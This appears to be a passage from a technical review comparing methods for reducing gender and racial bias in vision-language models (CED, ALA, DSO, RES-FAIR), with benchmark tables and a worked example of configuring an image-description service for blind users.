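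Averaging a model's answers over the original and steered versions can close a gap that is still fully present in the activations. Suppose a model answers "nurse" with a probability of 60% for a woman and 40% for a man in the same scene. With perfect steering, the man's steered version scores 60% and the woman's 40%, so both averages are 50%. If the steering covers only half the distance, both steered versions score 50%, so the averages are 55% for the woman and 45% for the man, and the gap is halved. If the steering goes 50% too far, the averages are 45% for the woman and 55% for the man, and the gap is reversed. This fits results from LLaVA-1.5, where bias fell as the steering strength rose from 1 to 3, then rose by about the same amount by 9.

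The next table compares CED with the explanation prompt, in per cent. Lower is better for bias and higher for MMBench.

| Model | Bias: none | Explanation | CED | MMBench: none | Explanation | CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 | 13.6 | 7.9 | 62.9 | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 81.7 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 82.6 | 76.0 | 82.4 |

CED also reduced racial bias on ModSCAN by 48% on average. For the word "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5's choices of Black faces fell from 39% to 29% and its choices of white faces rose from 12% to 25%.

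CED did far better on these tests than GenProj, the projection method that barely changed anything. But CED had an advantage, because Xiao and colleagues chose its strength for each model using a tenth of each test set, while GenProj had no strength to tune. Nobody has compared CED with GGSS.

The weighting in step 4 of CED seems to matter little, and a plain average would probably do as well. At the main setting, the weights can never be more uneven than 59 to 41, and making them 16 times more sensitive changed LLaVA's bias only from 7.86% to 7.99%. Choosing the layer does help, since combining the predictions at the final layer lowered bias only to 11.1%.

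When applied to gender, CED took 7.8 seconds to generate 128 tokens on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 5.5 seconds for the unmodified model and 10.2 for reprompting. Applying it to race requires three alternative versions of each person instead of one, so the delay should be longer. The software must also classify every user's photograph by gender or race, and someone who fits none of its categories gets the wrong alternatives.

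CED isn't designed to stop a model from mentioning protected attributes. In a published example, LLaVA described a female CEO as "attractive", and the description produced with CED omitted that word but still called her a woman. It also changed her clothes from a brown jacket and white shirt to a pink and white outfit, so at least one of the descriptions is wrong. Averaging would presumably also interfere with answers to direct questions about someone's gender, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

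### Adjusting the scores of individual words

Jung, Chai and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*, intervene at the last possible moment. Their method (ALA) leaves the activations alone and changes the logits:

$$z_i' = z_i - \lambda\,(t - s)\,\beta_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. One small classifier scores the person in the image ($s$) and another scores the text written so far ($t$), both on a scale from, say, −1 for male to +1 for female. $\beta_i$ is a fixed score for how strongly the word signals gender. The adjustment applies only when the word the model is about to write has a $|\beta|$ of at least 0.1.

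For example, suppose a photograph of a man has $s = -0.9$. The model is about to write "She", which has a logit of 12, while "He" has 10. Adding "She" would give the text a score of $t = 0.9$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 for "She" and −0.5 for "He", and $\lambda$ is 2, the adjustment is $2 \times 1.8 \times 0.5 = 1.8$. This lowers "She" to 10.2 and raises "He" to 11.8, so the model writes "He".

This is the *alignment* mode, which corrects words that do not match the picture. The *neutral* mode is the closer substitute for removal. It sets $s$ to 0 and uses absolute values in the formula, so "he" and "she" both score lower and "the person" can score highest.

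Jung and colleagues measured how often descriptions of FACET photographs used the wrong gender. Their score combines the overall error rate with the difference in error rates between men and women. Lower scores are better, and gender-neutral wording counts as correct.

| Model | None | Alignment | Neutral | Predicted gender stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
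| PaliGemma | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.03 | 3.6 |

The alignment mode's gains are within the margins of error. The neutral mode scored near-perfectly on Qwen mostly because the model stopped mentioning gender. The prompt made results worse in all three models, probably because it presents the classifier's uncertain guess as fact. ALA is safer in this respect because a score near 0 for an unclear image leads to neutral wording instead of a confident mistake.

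Corrections can be uneven between groups. In PaliGemma, the neutral mode at a strength of 10 removed 86% of the cases where the model called a woman a man, but only 2% of the cases where it called a man a woman. At a strength of 100, it removed nearly all of both errors.

For race, ALA uses a word list instead of a text classifier. It lowered the frequency of explicit racial terms in LLaVA's descriptions from 28.2 to 0.19. The score counts the kind of word that the method suppresses, so this drop is less impressive than it looks. Both the list and the score might well miss a phrase like "dark skin". In the published example, "traditional Indian garb" became "traditional clothing" and the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Suppressing gender in the same description had a larger side effect, changing a dancer on a stage into one of a group of people at an outdoor festival.

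ALA can also improve answers to a specific question. LLaVA labelled 94% of the female doctors in FACET as nurses, and ALA reduced this to 21%. But this test used an image classifier trained specifically to tell doctors from nurses, so part of the improvement comes from that second model.

ALA's main advantages are that it adds only 1.2% to the running time and keeps the attribute available. In alignment mode, LLaVA named people's gender correctly 87% of the time when asked, the same as before. Jung and colleagues did not compare ALA with Ratzlaff and colleagues' removal methods, saying that these need gradients for each image. That is true of PARzero but not of PAR.

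### Learning the edit from the model's answers

Removal assumes that deleting an attribute will make answers fairer. Direct Steering Optimization (DSO), by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, skips this assumption and searches for whatever edit makes the answers fairer. It changes activations $h$ at the normalisation steps of the language model:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(a \odot h + b).$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and $\lambda$ is the strength. DSO learns the vectors $a$ and $b$ by reinforcement learning, which adjusts them by trial and error to earn a higher reward. DSO is therefore not training-free, even though the model's weights never change.

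In each of 600 training samples, the model picks between a man and a woman with the same occupation. The reward is −1 if it picks the gender it usually picks for that occupation and +1 if it picks the other. If the model picks the man as the doctor 70% of the time, the average reward is $-0.7 + 0.3 = -0.4$, the negative of the 40-point gap between men and women. With equal numbers of samples per occupation, raising the average reward therefore directly lowers Per-Occupation Bias.

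Two further terms limit the harm to the model's abilities. One penalises large values in $a$ and $b$, which keeps most entries at or near zero. The other caps how far the edited model's output probabilities may drift from the original's, measured by KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this cap limits the loss of ability, but only loosely, since a divergence of just 0.08 would still allow accuracy to fall by 20 points.

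The table shows results on SocialCounterfactuals, in per cent. "Low" is a strength between 0.2 and 0.8, chosen to keep the score on MMMU, a general benchmark, within one standard error of the original score. Accuracy is measured on pictures where only one of the two people has the occupation in question.

| Model | Bias: none | Low | Full | Accuracy: none | Low | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
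| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.7 | 22.9 | 15.9 | 95.7 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.8 | 15.4 | 8.7 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.9 | 23.5 | 10.7 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 19.3 | 15.0 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.2 | 24.6 | 23.4 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 88.0 |

DSO lowered bias in every model, which neither CAA nor ITI did in the same test. Its side effects varied widely. At full strength, it did not reduce accuracy in Gemma-3-12B but made Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrong about one clear picture in five. Text-only models can instead decline to answer more often. Qwen2.5-3B's bias fell from 60 to 6%, but the share of clear questions that it declined to answer rose from 14 to 46%.

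The method is also limited to binary gender and occupations, and in every multimodal test the model chooses between two people. An edit trained on such choices may not reduce bias in salary estimates or descriptions.

Lan and colleagues also use the model's answers to choose what to edit, but without reinforcement learning. Their method, RES-FAIR, takes two activations from each of the later layers, one entering the layer and one following attention. It sorts them by whether they lead to a fair or a biased answer and averages each group. It then removes the "biased" direction and strengthens the "fair" one. As printed, the formula for strengthening keeps only the part of the activation along the fair direction, which would destroy almost everything else the model needs. The team reports that general reasoning survives, so the code presumably makes a milder edit.

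They ask models for opinions about groups, such as which gender does a better job in some occupation, with the picture only as a reference. A fair answer is "both" or "equal". They found that models often give the fair answer while their probabilities still strongly favour one group, and that even Qwen2.5-VL-32B, much larger than the models in most removal tests, had trouble answering fairly. They report that RES-FAIR improves both the answers and the probabilities. This is useful evidence about stated opinions, but a model that calls the genders equal may still treat a man and a woman in a photograph differently.

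### How the options compare

| Method | Best suited to | Access needed | Labelled data | Running cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Mentions | Activations at every layer | None for individuals | Negligible | Drops occupations, unreliable for gender |
| GGSS | Outcome gaps | Projector output | Several versions of each photograph | Negligible | At high strength, the model cannot name the attribute |
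| Prompting | Mentions, in some models | None | None | A longer prompt, or nearly double the time for reprompting | Can widen gaps or lower accuracy |
| CED | Outcome gaps | Vision and language layers | 1,000 photographs per group | 42% more time for gender | Must classify each person, can change other details |
| ALA | Wrong or unwanted words | Word scores and image features | Faces, and texts or a word list | 1.2% more time | Depends on its classifiers, may miss indirect wording |
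| DSO | Choices between people | Activations in the language model | 600 samples with gender and occupation | Negligible | Needs training, can lower accuracy at full strength |

Every method also requires labelled test data, because its outcomes must be tested by group. Sun and colleagues warn that anyone who can use an attribute direction to reduce bias can also use it to amplify bias.

### A worked decision: describing images for blind users

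Suppose an operator runs Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own servers to describe photographs for blind users. The operator wants the model to stop mentioning people's race unprompted, to answer when a user asks what someone looks like, and to stop favouring men when a user asks which person is the doctor.

For race mentions, the operator should try an instruction first, because it takes minutes to write and the operator can tell from a few hundred test photographs whether it works on this model. If it fails, the choice is between PAR and ALA. PAR has the stronger evidence on open-ended replies, but it also made LLaVA leave out some people's occupations. ALA seems the better fit because it acts only when the model is about to write a listed word. The operator can also turn ALA off when a user asks about appearance, without processing the image again. The operator should add phrases like "dark skin" to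 the tests and check that the rest of the description still matches the photograph.

The doctor question needs a different method. CED starts by assigning the image to one gender, which makes little sense for a picture of a man and a woman. GGSS has no published test on such pictures, but DSO does, and its figures allow a rough calculation. The table assumes 1,000 requests, of which 900 show one person with the occupation and 100 show a man and a woman who both have it, and compares each option with the unedited Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

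| | Bias | Extra wrong answers in 900 clear pictures | Choices that no longer follow the bias, in 100 unclear ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, low strength | 15.4% | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, full strength | 8.7% | 149 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, full strength | 15.0% | 10 | 5 |

(Moving one choice from the favoured gender to the other narrows the gap by two, so a drop of 10.4 points in 100 pictures is about five choices.)

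Editing Qwen at full strength is clearly not worthwhile, even though it gives the lowest bias score. At low strength, the gains and losses are nearly equal, and the decision depends on who the extra errors affect. If most of the seven are female doctors whom the model now overlooks, the edit defeats its purpose. The published accuracy figures don't separate men from women, so the operator would have to measure this.

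Switching to Gemma-3-12B at full strength would bring no clear advantage, since it has about the same bias as Qwen at low strength and makes about three more mistakes in 900 clear pictures. The operator may as well keep Qwen at low strength, provided that the extra errors do not fall mainly on women. The operator would still have to test ALA and DSO together, since their developers tested each one alone.
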